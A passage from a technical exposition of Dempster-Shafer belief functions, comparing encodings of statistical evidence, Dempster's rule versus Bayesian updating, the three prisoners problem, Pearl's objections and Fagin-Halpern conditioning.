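Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, showed that this is the normalised plausibility of a belief function under three assumptions:

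1. Each feature has a score vⱼ = βⱼφⱼ + αⱼ, where the constants αⱼ add up to β₀. A positive score supports θ₁ and a negative score supports θ₂.
2. The feature gives a simple support function with mass 1 − exp(−|vⱼ|) on the class it supports.
3. The features count as independent items of evidence, so Dempster's rule combines them.

A simple support function with mass s has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − s), which here is exp(|vⱼ|). The ratio of the plausibility of θ₁ to that of θ₂ is therefore exp(vⱼ) for each feature, whatever the sign of the score. Multiplying these ratios adds the scores, and the combined ratio is exp(β₀ + β₁φ₁ + … + β_Jφ_J). Normalising gives the logistic formula. ∎

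With more than two classes, each feature has a separate score for each class. A positive score supports the class, and a negative score supports the set of all the others. Either way, combining the evidence multiplies the plausibility of the class relative to the others by the exponential of the score. Normalising gives the *softmax* formula, which divides the exponential of each class's total score by the sum of these exponentials. Many neural networks use softmax in their final layer, so the result also applies to them, with the outputs of the last hidden layer as the features.

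The belief-function interpretation requires the independence in the third assumption, but logistic regression does not require conditionally independent features, because training chooses all the coefficients together. If the same feature appears twice, for example, training can divide its coefficient between the two copies. The constant β₀ reflects how common each class was in the training data, so the uniform prior implicit in normalising does not make the classifier treat the classes as equally common.

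Denœux argues that the underlying belief function contains useful information that the probabilities lack. If two features both have a score of 0, all the mass is on {θ₁, θ₂}. If their scores are 3 and −3, the mass is 0.487 on each class and 0.026 on {θ₁, θ₂}. The probability of θ₁ is 0.5 in both cases, even though the features provide no evidence in the first case and conflicting evidence in the second.

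However, training determines only the sum of the constants αⱼ. Subtracting 3 from one constant and adding 3 to another turns scores of 3 and −3 into two zeros without changing the classifier's probabilities. With more than two classes, the coefficients βⱼ are not unique either. Denœux chooses the values that minimise the sum of the squared scores over the training data, following the principle of least commitment. Whether a case counts as ignorance or conflict therefore depends partly on this choice.

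Denœux tested the method on heart attack data from 462 South African men, using age and cholesterol as features. Choosing the more plausible class, which is also the more probable one, was wrong in 31.4% of cases. A more cautious rule chose a class only if its belief was at least as high as the other's plausibility. It was wrong in 12.0% of cases and made no choice in 42.2%. Guessing at random in the undecided cases would have brought the total error to 33.1%, so the classifier did little better than chance on them. A Bayesian could also decline to choose when the probability is near 0.5, without using a belief function.

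## Independent observations from a statistical model

A statistical model, or sampling model, specifies the probability P(x | θ) of every possible observation x under every value θ of an unknown *parameter*, such as a coin's probability of heads. The model supplies the likelihoods, whereas the likelihoods for a witness's testimony often have to be guessed. With a prior, any belief function whose singleton plausibilities are proportional to the likelihoods leads to the Bayesian posterior. But many belief functions meet this condition, and without a prior they give different beliefs. Statisticians have proposed several ways of choosing one, which differ most in how they handle repeated observations.

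### Relative likelihood as plausibility

In his 1976 book, Shafer proposed dividing each likelihood by the largest one and using the results as the singleton plausibilities of a consonant belief function:

pl(θ) = P(x | θ) / max P(x | θ′) over all θ′.

The functions m₁ and m₂ in the running example come from this formula. Consonance is a strong assumption because it excludes any conflict within the evidence. According to course slides from NC State (2022), Shafer thought the assumption made sense when an effect is evidence for its cause, as with statistical data.

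The proposal fits existing statistical practice well. If a coin lands heads in 10 of 20 tosses, a heads probability of 0.3 has a relative likelihood of 0.84¹⁰, or about 0.17. Smaller values have lower relative likelihoods, so 0.17 is also the plausibility that the probability of heads is at most 0.3. Denœux (2022) points out in *Likelihood-based belief function* that this plausibility is the usual likelihood ratio statistic for such a hypothesis, and that the focal elements are the likelihood intervals statisticians already use.

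Shafer gave no formal justification for the formula in 1976. Denœux derives it from three principles:

1. *The likelihood principle.* Observations with proportional likelihoods have the same evidential meaning, even if they come from different experiments. For example, nine heads and three tails mean the same whether the experimenter planned 12 tosses or planned to stop at the third tail.
2. *Agreement with Bayes' rule.* By the agreement theorem, the singleton plausibilities must be c · P(x | θ) for some constant c.
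3. *Least commitment.* Among the belief functions that remain, one should choose the least informative.

Denœux measures informativeness by commonality. Commonalities multiply under Dempster's rule, so a belief function whose commonalities are all close to 1 has little effect on whatever it is combined with. The least informative function is the one with the highest commonality for every set.

To prove that this is Shafer's consonant function, let Q be its commonality function and Q′ that of any other function that agrees with Bayes' rule. No plausibility can exceed 1, so c is at most 1 divided by the largest likelihood. Hence Q′({θ}) ≤ Q({θ}) for every θ. Now take a larger set A. Any focal element that contains A also contains each member of A, so Q′(A) is at most the smallest Q′({θ}) in A, which is at most the smallest Q({θ}) in A. Because the focal elements of the consonant function are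 nested, those that contain the least plausible member of A contain all of A. So Q(A) equals the smallest Q({θ}) in A, and Q′(A) ≤ Q(A). ∎

The three encodings of e₁ compared earlier illustrate the result. The commonality of {b,c} is 0.25 under m₁, 0.125 under the non-nested version and 0 under the normalised likelihoods.

The third principle leaves some room for choice because, as Denœux notes, belief functions can be ranked by informativeness in several ways. One could instead prefer the function with the lowest beliefs. For e₁, that function assigns mass 0.25 to {a}, 0.5 to {a,b} and 0.25 to {a,c}. It has the same singleton plausibilities as m₁, but its belief in a is 0.25 rather than 0.5.

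### One observation or two?

The two items e₁ and e₂ can count as two observations or as a single joint observation with likelihoods 0.24, 0.24 and 0.12. Encoding the joint observation by relative likelihood gives the consonant function described earlier, with 0.5 on {a,b} and 0.5 on Θ. Encoding the items separately and applying Dempster's rule gives m₁ ⊕ m₂. The intervals from belief to plausibility are quite different:

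| Hypothesis | Encoded jointly | Encoded separately, then combined |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| b | 0 to 1 | 1/6 to 2/3 |
| c | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/3 |

The singleton plausibilities are proportional, so adding the prior removes the difference.

The gap is largest when strong observations conflict. For the four witnesses with reliability 0.9, two on each side, Dempster's rule gave an interval from 0.497 to 0.503. Encoding the four reports jointly gives an interval from 0 to 1, because their likelihood ratios cancel and the resulting belief function is vacuous. By the likelihood principle, the four reports together are equivalent to an irrelevant observation, but Dempster's rule gives different intervals for strong conflicting evidence and for no evidence.

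Aickin (2000), in *Connecting Dempster–Shafer Belief Functions with Likelihood-based Inference*, describes the problem as a failure to commute, because combining likelihoods and then forming beliefs gives a different result from forming beliefs and then combining them. Aickin proposes requiring belief to be committed to the model and to certain submodels, which makes likelihood inference very nearly a special case of Dempster-Shafer theory.

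Several reviewers of Shafer's book found the discrepancy unacceptable, and Shafer came to agree. *Belief Functions and Parametric Models* (Shafer 2008, first published in 1982 and reprinted by Yager and Liu) rejects relative likelihood as a general method. Shafer argued that a theory of evidence should require only judgements that people's evidence can guide, and that no evidence can guide the choice between counting e₁ and e₂ as one observation or two. He also objected that the method ignores where the model came from. He still thought the method might be of interest when someone is merely trying out a model for which there is no evidence.

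Other authors blamed Dempster's rule. Denœux keeps relative likelihood but, for independent observations, replaces the rule with the method from possibility theory described earlier, which multiplies the singleton plausibilities and rescales them. This always reproduces the joint encoding. He concedes that the failure of Dempster's rule here "remains to be convincingly explained" and suggests that different kinds of evidence may need different combination rules.

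### Dempster's auxiliary variables

Dempster's own method, which is older than Shafer's, does not have this problem. It describes an observation as the joint result of the parameter and an unobserved *auxiliary variable* U:

x = a(θ, U).

The distribution of U is known and does not depend on θ. After we observe x, each value of U is compatible with the parameter values for which the equation holds. We continue to use the distribution of U, except that we discard any value compatible with no θ and rescale the rest. The mass on a set A is then the probability of the values of U that are compatible with exactly A.

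In the first of two examples in *Dempster-Shafer Theory and Statistical Inference with Weak Beliefs* (Martin, Zhang and Liu, 2010), x is a measurement of θ with a normally distributed error of variance 1. Given x, each possible error is compatible with exactly one value of θ, so the belief function for θ is an ordinary probability distribution, normal with mean x. This distribution is the same as Fisher's fiducial distribution and the posterior from a flat prior.

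The second example is a coin with an unknown probability θ of heads. Each toss has its own auxiliary variable, a random number between 0 and 1, and lands heads if this number is at most θ. A head shows only that θ is at least the random number, and a tail shows that θ is below it. After seven heads in 12 tosses, θ must lie between the seventh and eighth smallest of the 12 random numbers. The belief that θ is at most 0.5 is the probability that the eighth smallest number is at most 0.5, and the plausibility is the probability that the seventh smallest is at most 0.5.

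| Method | Belief that θ ≤ 0.5 | Plausibility that θ ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's auxiliary variables | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Relative likelihood of all 12 tosses | 0 | 0.846 |
| Bayes' rule with a uniform prior | 0.291 | 0.291 |

For discrete observations, the method always agrees with Bayes' rule when there is a prior. Before rescaling, the plausibility of θ is the probability that U satisfies x = a(θ, U), which is P(x | θ) by construction. If two observations have independent auxiliary variables, encoding them jointly gives the same result as encoding them separately and combining them by Dempster's rule, because the set of parameter values compatible with both is the intersection of the sets compatible with each.

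Dempster's method also gives m₁ for e₁. Suppose that e₁ occurs if a random number between 0 and 1 is at most P(e₁ | θ). Numbers up to 0.2 are compatible with all three hypotheses, numbers from 0.2 to 0.4 with a and b, and numbers from 0.4 to 0.8 with a alone. Larger numbers are compatible with none, so we discard them. Dividing the probabilities of the three remaining ranges, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, by 0.8 gives the masses of m₁. Dempster's method and relative likelihood therefore give the same masses for a single yes-or-no observation of this kind, and they differ only when we encode several observations jointly.

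Denœux's main objection is that many different auxiliary variables can produce the same sampling model. Since nobody observes the auxiliary variable U, it is hard to justify choosing one over another except on practical grounds.

John Aitchison raised a different objection when Dempster presented the method to the Royal Statistical Society in 1968. As Shafer describes it, an observation equally probable under two hypotheses can still move their upper and lower probabilities closer together.

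For example, suppose the balls in an urn are either half red and half blue or half red and half green, and we draw a red ball. Dempster's model for three outcomes divides a total of 1 at random among the three colours, with all divisions equally likely. With the red and blue urn, the ball is red if the number for blue is at least the number for red. With the red and green urn, it is red if the number for green is at least the number for red. Each event has probability 1/2, and both occur if red has the smallest number, which has probability 1/3. The probability that at least one occurs is therefore 2/3, and each occurs without the other with probability 1/6. Dividing by 2/3 gives each urn a belief of 1/4 and a plausibility of 3/4, although a red ball is equally likely from either urn. After ten red balls, drawn with replacement, the interval for each urn is 0.496 to 0.504.

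Dennis Lindley put Aitchison's example to Shafer at a conference in 1973. Shafer conceded the point and suggested relative likelihood as a possible alternative, since it leaves both urns at 0 to 1. After giving up relative likelihood in 1982, he defended Dempster's method only for cases where we know just that the outcomes are random, so the model must include every possible distribution of colours. A model with only two urns contains further information, so his justification does not cover it.

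### Smets's generalised Bayesian theorem

Smets designed another method for medical diagnosis, in a dissertation of 1978. For each disease, doctors have separate records of how often it produces various symptoms. Smets treated these records as independent items of evidence, one for each hypothesis. In terms of auxiliary variables, a separate random draw for each disease determines which symptom the patient would have if that disease were the cause. Once we see the symptom x, the diseases that remain possible are those whose draw gave x. Before rescaling, the mass on a set A is therefore

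∏ P(x | θ) over all θ in A, times ∏ [1 − P(x | θ)] over all θ not in A.

For e₁, the product for {a} is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384. The probability that no hypothesis remains is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096, so we divide by 0.904. The belief in a is 0.425 and the plausibility is 0.885, compared with 0.5 and 1 under m₁. Adding up the masses gives two simpler formulas, again before rescaling:

Pl(A) = 1 − ∏ [1 − P(x | θ)] over all θ in A

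Q(A) = ∏ P(x | θ) over all θ in A.

Smets called this the *generalised Bayesian theorem*. It also applies when we can describe the symptoms of each disease only with a belief function. The plausibility of x given θ then replaces P(x | θ). If we instead have probabilities for the symptoms given each disease, and a prior probability for each hypothesis, the theorem reduces to Bayes' theorem.

In a 1993 paper that Yager and Liu also reprint, Smets derived the formulas from two requirements. The first is that if two observations are conditionally independent given each hypothesis, combining their separate belief functions must give the belief function based on both observations. The second, a broader version of the likelihood principle, is that the plausibility of an observation given a group of hypotheses may depend only on the plausibilities of the observation and of its negation given each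 hypothesis in the group.

The formula for Q shows why the first requirement holds. Under conditional independence, the joint likelihood of each hypothesis is the product of its separate likelihoods, so the joint commonality of every set is also the product of its separate commonalities. Encoding e₁ and e₂ jointly or separately gives the same interval for a, from 0.326 to 0.488.

This method assumes that the observations are independent given each hypothesis and that the draws for different hypotheses are independent of one another. Bayes' rule needs only the first assumption, and changing the second does not affect the ratios between singleton plausibilities. If all three hypotheses share one random number, e₁ gives m₁ instead, but the same prior still gives the same posterior.

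Aitchison's objection applies here too. In the urn example, Smets's method gives each urn an interval from 1/3 to 2/3 after one red ball. The results also depend on the absolute size of the likelihoods. If someone reports e₁ together with the result of rolling an unrelated ten-sided die, all three likelihoods fall to a tenth. The interval between belief and plausibility for a then shrinks from (0.425 to 0.885) to (0.560 to 0.595), even though the die roll gives no information about a, b or c. Shafer warned that the method gives sensible results only with a fairly small number of hypotheses, because adding more weakens all the beliefs.

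### Which requirements can a method meet?

Shafer concluded in 1982 that the right encoding depends on the evidence for the model. He recommended Dempster's method for pure randomness and Smets's for hypotheses with separate records. He recommended the fiducial method, which gives normalised likelihoods, when the whole model comes from the known errors of one measuring instrument. In his example, four measurements of an unknown whole number are −2, 1, 0 and 9. Combining them gives a probability of 0.533 that the number is 2, which is their average. If each reading has a 1% chance of being meaningless, the outlying 9 has much less influence. The belief that the number is between −1 and 1 becomes 0.873, and the belief that it is 2 falls to 0.025.

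The fiducial method has a special status among these encodings. Suppose we require that

1. the belief function depends only on the ratios between the likelihoods,
2. the singleton plausibilities are proportional to the likelihoods, and
3. for conditionally independent observations, encoding jointly gives the same result as encoding separately and applying Dempster's rule.

If the frame is finite and observations can have any positive likelihood ratios, only normalised likelihoods meet all three requirements.

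The proof for two hypotheses starts with an observation that is equally probable under both. Let r be the commonality of the whole frame divided by that of either hypothesis. Two such observations are jointly also equally probable under both hypotheses, so r² = r, and r is 0 or 1. If r were 1, the observation's belief function would be vacuous. But an observation with a likelihood ratio of 2 and another with a ratio of 1/2 are also equally probable jointly, so their combination would have to be vacuous. Dempster's rule gives a vacuous result only if both functions are vacuous, and a vacuous function cannot have a ratio of 2. So r = 0, and the equally probable observation has a mass of 1/2 on each hypothesis. Adding it to any other observation leaves the likelihood ratios unchanged, so it must also leave the belief function unchanged. Combining anything with a Bayesian belief function gives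 a Bayesian one, so every observation's belief function must already be Bayesian. Its masses are then the normalised likelihoods. With more hypotheses, the same argument applies to each pair. ∎

Relative likelihood fails the third requirement, and the methods of Dempster and Smets fail the first. Normalised likelihoods meet all three, but they represent an uninformative observation by a uniform distribution. They always give the same posterior as Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, so using belief functions in this case adds nothing to a Bayesian analysis.

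Walley (1987) allows the prior evidence to be a belief function as well. For a finite number of parameter values, he characterises the representations for which Dempster's rule may combine independent observations, and those for which it is consistent with Bayes' rule. These representations depend not only on the sampling model but also on an arbitrary partition of the parameter values and an arbitrary scale parameter, which might reflect the evidence for the model.

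Versions of fiducial and likelihood inference are the two extremes of the possible extensions to larger sets. Walley suggested an alternative to Dempster's rule because of the range between them, but he found both rules inadequate in some cases. He concluded that there are "serious objections" to any theory of statistical inference based on Dempster's rule. Shafer would presumably reply that the evidence for the model can settle the choices Walley calls arbitrary. That works for an instrument whose errors have been recorded over a long period, but most statistical models have much weaker support, as Shafer emphasised.

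### Sure loss

Walley and Serafín Moral raised another objection to relative likelihood. If the plausibilities are upper probabilities, and therefore limits on acceptable betting rates, someone who uses them can be certain to lose money.

Suppose an observation indicates one of 100 hypotheses. It indicates the true one with probability 0.1 and otherwise one of the other 99 at random. The indicated hypothesis has a likelihood of 0.1, and each of the others has a likelihood of 0.9/99, or about 0.009. The largest relative likelihood among the others is therefore 0.091, so the belief in the indicated hypothesis is 1 − 0.091 = 0.909. Suppose also that a ticket pays €1 if the observation indicates the true hypothesis. Before the observation, the ticket has a 10% chance of paying whichever hypothesis is true, so someone who accepts the model should be willing to sell it for 10 cents. After the observation,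 they would buy it back for 90 cents and so lose 80 cents in every case.

Denœux replies that he does not interpret plausibilities as betting prices, so the idea of a sure loss does not apply to them. His position is consistent with treating belief functions as evidence. The belief of 0.909 reflects an observation that favours the named hypothesis over each rival by 11 to 1, and combining it with a uniform prior gives the correct probability of 0.1. But a belief of 0.909 in something that is false 90% of the time is easy to misread, and the reply offers no way to act on it without a prior. Smets's method gives the named hypothesis a more cautious interval, from 0.064 to 0.157.

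A related problem with Dempster's method is that its beliefs have no guaranteed long-run frequency properties. Martin and colleagues' *weak belief* method enlarges the focal elements just enough to provide such guarantees. In simulations, it performed well compared with popular classical methods. However, enlarging focal elements generally changes the ratios between singleton plausibilities, so combining the result with a prior need not give the Bayesian posterior.

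### Maximum and average likelihood

Scientists often want to compare groups of parameter values, such as "the treatment has some effect" against "it has none". Relative likelihood can disagree with Bayes' rule in these comparisons, even when there is a prior. The consonant plausibility of a group depends on the highest likelihood of any value in it, whereas Bayes' rule averages the likelihoods of all its values, weighted by the prior.

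In the running example, suppose we compare a with "not a", which covers b and c, after observing e₁. The maximum likelihood under "not a" is 0.4, so the plausibilities of a and "not a" are 1 and 0.5. Combining these with a prior of 0.5 for each gives a probability of 0.667 for a. But the average likelihood under "not a" is 0.32, as calculated earlier, so the correct posterior is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.32) = 0.714, the same as on the full frame.

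Relative likelihood never understates the support for a group relative to a single hypothesis, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The other encodings that agree with Bayes' rule on single hypotheses are no better, because the plausibility of a group is at least that of its most plausible member. With normalised likelihoods, for instance, the plausibilities of a and "not a" are 4/7 and 3/7, which would give a posterior of only 0.571 for a.

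The error can be much larger when a group contains many values. Suppose a coin has prior probability 0.5 of being exactly fair. If it is not fair, all values for its probability of heads are equally probable. The coin lands heads in 15 of 20 tosses. The best-fitting value, 0.75, makes this result about 14 times as probable as a fair coin does, so comparing maximum likelihoods gives a probability of 0.07 that the coin is fair. The likelihood averaged over all values is only about three times the likelihood for a fair coin, so the Bayesian posterior is 0.24.

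With 10 heads in 20 tosses, no probability of heads fits better than 0.5, but values very close to 0.5 fit almost equally well. "Fair" and "not fair" therefore both have a plausibility of 1, and the posterior for "fair" from maximum likelihoods stays at 0.5. The Bayesian posterior for "fair" rises to 0.79 because most other values fit the result badly. Relative likelihood can never favour "fair" over "not fair" in this model, however many tosses split evenly, because values close enough to 0.5 always fit almost as well.

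## Partly known priors and likelihoods

People often know a prior only in part. For example, a doctor may know only that at least 30% of patients like this one have a certain disease, so the prior probability of H, the hypothesis that this patient has the disease, is between 0.3 and 1. A belief function with mass 0.3 on H and 0.7 on the frame {H, not-H} gives the same bounds, because H then has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 1.

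One way to update these bounds on new evidence is to encode the evidence as a second belief function and apply Dempster's rule. The other is to apply Bayes' rule to every prior within the bounds, here every probability of H from 0.3 to 1, and take the lowest and highest posteriors.

Suppose the prior puts mass 0.3 on H and 0.7 on the frame, and the evidence favours H by 4 to 1. The consonant encoding of the evidence puts 0.75 on H and 0.25 on the frame. Dempster's rule leaves 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 on the frame and puts the rest on H, so the interval for H is 0.825 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, priors from 0.3 to 1 give posteriors from 12/19, or about 0.632, to 1.

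If the evidence instead favours not-H by 4 to 1, Dempster's rule discards a conflict of 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. Rescaling the remaining mass leaves 0.097 on H, 0.677 on not-H and 0.226 on the frame.

| Evidence | Dempster's rule | Bayes' rule for every prior |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 for H | 0.825 to 1 | 0.632 to 1 |
| 4 to 1 against H | 0.097 to 0.323 | 0.097 to 1 |

A Bayesian would need a prior of 0.541 to reach 0.825 in the first case and 0.656 to reach 0.323 in the second. Dempster's interval therefore corresponds to priors from 0.541 to 1 when the evidence supports H, and from 0.3 to 0.656 when it opposes H, although the doctor's knowledge of the prior is the same in both cases.

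The encoding of the evidence matters again. With normalised likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, Dempster's rule gives exact probabilities for H, 0.851 in the first case and 0.263 in the second. Bayes' rule gives the same values from a prior of 0.588, the normalised plausibility of H before the evidence.

### Why Dempster's intervals are narrower

In *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, Kyburg proved that Dempster's rule never gives a wider interval than Bayesian updating of the whole set of probability distributions, and can give a narrower one. The proof covers evidence that establishes for certain that the truth lies in a particular set of possibilities, and Kyburg extended the result to simple support functions. Pearl notes that Dempster and Shafer had already observed the result for conditioning.

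The result holds for any consonant encoding. Let P range over the priors within the bounds, and let P(A, e) be the probability that A is true and the evidence e occurs. The upper end of the interval for A is then

Dempster's rule: max P(A, e) / max P(e)

Bayes' rule for every prior: max [P(A, e) / P(e)].

The first formula holds because a prior within the bounds can assign the mass of each focal element to any of its members. P(A, e) is largest when the mass of each focal element that overlaps A goes to the member of the overlap with the highest likelihood. Under a consonant encoding, that likelihood is proportional to the plausibility of the overlap. Summing over the focal elements gives the unnormalized plausibility of A under Dempster's rule, and the same argument with the whole frame in place of A gives the normalizing constant.

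Now take the prior with the largest P(A, e). Its posterior for A is max P(A, e) / P(e), and its P(e) cannot exceed max P(e). So this posterior is at least as high as Dempster's upper end. The lower ends follow by applying the argument to the complement of A. ∎

In the second case above, with likelihoods of 0.25 for H and 1 for not-H, the upper end of Dempster's interval is 0.25/0.775. The numerator uses a prior of 1 on H, while the denominator uses a prior of 0.3. The interval is narrow because these priors differ.

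With other encodings, Dempster's rule can give an answer outside the Bayesian interval. In the mafia boss example, adding an irrelevant observation encoded as 1/3 on each assassin lowers Mary's probability from 1/2 to 1/3 under Dempster's rule, while Bayes' rule leaves it at 1/2.

Narrower intervals make more decisions possible, but Kyburg doubted this was a benefit. In one of his examples, Dempster conditioning gives a probability of exactly 0.8 that a ball from an urn is magnetic. Someone who accepts this number must buy a ticket that costs $0.75 and pays $1 if the ball is magnetic. The Bayesian interval extends below 0.75, so either buying or refusing is reasonable. Kyburg thought a rule for evidence should not settle such a choice when the evidence does not.

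However, the Bayesian interval can be too wide to be useful. If 70% of soft berries and 60% of red berries are good to eat, Dempster's rule puts the chance that a soft red berry is good at 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78, whereas the set of all compatible distributions allows any value from 0 to 1. Kyburg points out that 0.78 is correct if half of all berries are good and softness and redness are conditionally independent, which are the conditions for combining posteriors.

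Complete ignorance is the extreme case, where the interval for H runs from 0 to 1. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show that updating every prior in the set cannot narrow this interval, however strong the evidence. Evidence favouring H by a million to one leaves it unchanged, because the set includes priors of 0 and 1. Dempster's rule narrows it to 0.999999 to 1. According to Kyburg, Dempster preferred his stronger rule partly for this reason.

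### The three prisoners

In the most discussed example, a likelihood is unknown. A fair lottery has picked one of three prisoners, a, b and c, for a pardon, and the other two will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. The jailer, who knows the result and doesn't lie, says "b". What is now the probability that a has the pardon?

If b has the pardon, the jailer has to say "c", and if c has it, he has to say "b". If a has it, he can say either. Let α be the probability that he then says "b":

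| Pardoned | Jailer's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | α/3 |
| a | c | (1 − α)/3 |
| b | c | 1/3 |
| c | b | 1/3 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a has the pardon after the answer "b" is

(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α/(1 + α).

If the jailer chooses at random, α = 1/2 and the probability stays at 1/3. If we know nothing about α, the posterior can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

The belief function for this problem has three focal elements, each with mass 1/3. One contains both outcomes in which a has the pardon, and the other two contain one outcome each. Conditioning on the answer "b" by Dempster's rule removes the outcome in which b has the pardon and moves the whole 1/3 for a to the outcome in which the jailer says "b". The masses for a and c are then equal, so each has belief and plausibility 1/2.

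This is the Bayesian answer for α = 1. Fagin and Halpern interpret Dempster conditioning generally as adding the assumption that the observed event happens whenever it can. That might be true of this jailer. But if he had said "c", Dempster's rule would have moved the 1/3 to the other outcome and again made the probability of a 1/2, which requires α = 0. Gong and Meng call this a logical fallacy, since no jailer can be certain to say "b" and also certain to say "c".

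It also leads to a sure loss for anyone who bets at these probabilities. Prisoner a would sell a ticket that pays €1 if he is pardoned for 33 cents before asking, and buy it back for 50 cents after either answer. The *geometric rule*, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed as an alternative to Dempster's, errs in the opposite direction. It sets the unknown likelihood to 0, which leaves prisoner a with no chance of a pardon after either answer.

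A Bayesian who rules out b and rescales the other probabilities makes the same mistake, as in the earlier puzzle of the three boxes. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) explains that this rescaling is correct only if the jailer is equally likely to say "b" whether a or c has the pardon, which again means α = 1.

Economists know Dempster conditioning as *maximum-likelihood updating*. One keeps only the distributions that made the observed event most probable and conditions those on the event. Here the probability of hearing "b" is (1 + α)/3, which is highest when α = 1, so one keeps only the distribution with α = 1. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences. In *Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity of the Core*, Kajii and Ui (2004) gave a simple proof that it is equivalent to Dempster's.

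The simple support function for a partially reliable witness also sets an unknown likelihood to 1, the probability q that an unreliable witness would report H. With a reliability of 0.9 and a prior of 0.01, this gives H a posterior of 0.092, whereas other values of q can give any posterior from 0.092 to 1. Setting the unknown likelihood to 1 therefore gives the lowest possible posterior for the witness's claim, but the highest for a's pardon.

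### Pearl's sandwich objection

Pearl objects that belief functions can violate what he calls the sandwich principle, that the present degree of belief in a claim should lie between the degrees that learning B and learning not-B would produce. In the three prisoners problem, prisoner a's degree of belief in his pardon is 1/3 before he hears the answer and 1/2 after either answer. This objection does not depend on interpreting belief as a bound on probability.

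Pearl gives another example in which nothing conflicts, so the rescaling in Dempster's rule cannot explain its result. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a fair coin to choose his guess. The coin puts mass 1/2 on "Peter guesses ham" and 1/2 on "Peter guesses turkey". Neither implies that he is right, so the belief that Paul wins is 0. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, his belief that he wins rises to 1/2, because one side of the coin now guarantees a win. It also rises to 1/2 if he learns that the sandwich is turkey.

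Pearl traces the problem to his interpretation of belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which he calls a *probability of provability*. In this account, the evidence supplies a random set of axioms. A claim that none of the possible sets proves can become provable from some of them once we add B, and from others once we add not-B. Belief in the claim can therefore be 0 now but positive after we learn either B or not-B.

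A prisoner who acted on such beliefs might be content to wait for the verdict, but then decide to attempt an escape after hearing the jailer's answer, whatever it was. He could also pay for answers that give him no information, or change his mind just by imagining them. Pearl concludes that belief functions cannot directly guide rational decisions.

Kerkvliet and Meester (2015), in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, defend the belief of 0. In their version, x is the result of a fair coin toss and y is a number produced in some unknown way. Knowing the value of y gives a belief of 1/2 that x and y match. Before y is known, the belief in a match is 0, because without information about how y is produced, it might always be the opposite of x.

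This defence works for their example but not for Pearl's. Peter tosses the coin without knowing anything about the sandwich, so the toss is independent of the sandwich, and Paul's chance of winning is 1/2 whatever Mary made. Pearl shows that no belief function can give "Peter is right" a probability of exactly 1/2 while leaving the sandwich completely unknown. The belief of 0 comes from leaving out this independence, which we know in Pearl's example but not in Kerkvliet and Meester's.

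### Shafer's reply

Shafer replied that belief functions were never meant to be bounds on an unknown probability. He said he chose the name "belief function" to prevent this interpretation. Every belief function has a set of compatible probability distributions, but for evidence such as testimony he called the set "a purely mathematical construct, with no conceptual significance".

His reason is where the numbers come from. The 0.9 comes from Shafer's past experience, and Betty's statement connects it to fallen limbs on this one occasion. Shafer calls such a connection *transitory*. The 0.9 is therefore not the frequency with which such witnesses prove that a limb fell. In the prisoners' lottery, by contrast, the probabilities directly describe how often each prisoner gets the pardon, and Shafer calls this connection *permanent*.

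Shafer also denies that Dempster's rule applies to the three prisoners. The rule requires independent items of evidence, and he takes independence to include an absence of bias in how the items interact. The jailer's answer is biased because it always leaves prisoner a among the possible survivors. Conditioning is strictly legitimate only with a *protocol*, a description of what we might learn and when. Without one, a Bayesian needs at least some reason to think that the information was not chosen in a biased way. Shafer says that if prisoner a has no evidence about how the jailer chooses, he has no good Bayesian argument either.

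Shafer finds the sandwich principle convincing only when we know in advance that we will learn either B or not-B and have a full probability model of how we will learn it. Following a comment by Nic Wilson, he adds that updating a set of distributions also violates the principle. In the three prisoners problem, for example, the lower end of the interval falls from 1/3 to 0 after either answer.

Shafer's reply preserves belief functions as a theory of evidence but gives up a common use of them, representing incomplete knowledge of a frequency. By his own account, such knowledge calls for probability bounds, and Dempster's rule needs a separate justification there. Halpern and Fagin's distinction between evidence and generalised probability leads to the same conclusion.

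The doctor's example depends on this distinction. If at least 30% of patients have the disease, all of them might, and one unfavourable test cannot bring the upper end down to 0.323. Suppose instead that 0.3 is the reliability of a colleague who has diagnosed the disease, and the test is a second source, with a reliability of 0.75, that has ruled it out. Dempster's rule then applies as it did when Betty and Sally contradicted each other, and gives 0.097 to 0.323. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a simulation of two such sources with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. Among the draws without a contradiction, the evidence proved the first source's claim in 73.6% and failed to refute it in 92.1%. Dempster's rule gives 73.7% and 92.1%.

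### Fagin-Halpern conditioning

Fagin and Halpern's alternative to Dempster conditioning, introduced earlier, uses the lowest and highest conditional probabilities in the compatible set. They proved that, whenever Bel(B) > 0,

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / [Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(not-A ∩ B)]

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / [Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(not-A ∩ B)].

The first formula follows from writing the conditional probability of A given B as x/(x + y), where x is the probability of A ∩ B and y is the probability of not-A ∩ B. The ratio is lowest when x is as small and y as large as the bounds allow, and a single distribution can attain both. Fagin and Halpern also showed that the result is always another belief function. Others found the formulas independently, and Dempster's 1967 paper already contains them in different notation.

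In the three prisoners problem, the event that a has the pardon and the jailer says "b" has belief 0 and plausibility 1/3. The event that c has the pardon and the jailer says "b" has probability exactly 1/3. The formulas therefore give the correct interval, from 0 to 1/2, for the posterior probability that a has the pardon.

The new rule restores the half of the sandwich principle that matters most to Pearl. If the belief in A is at least x given B and also given not-B, then every compatible distribution gives A a probability of at least x under both conditions, and therefore unconditionally. So the belief in A can no longer rise both when we learn B and when we learn not-B.

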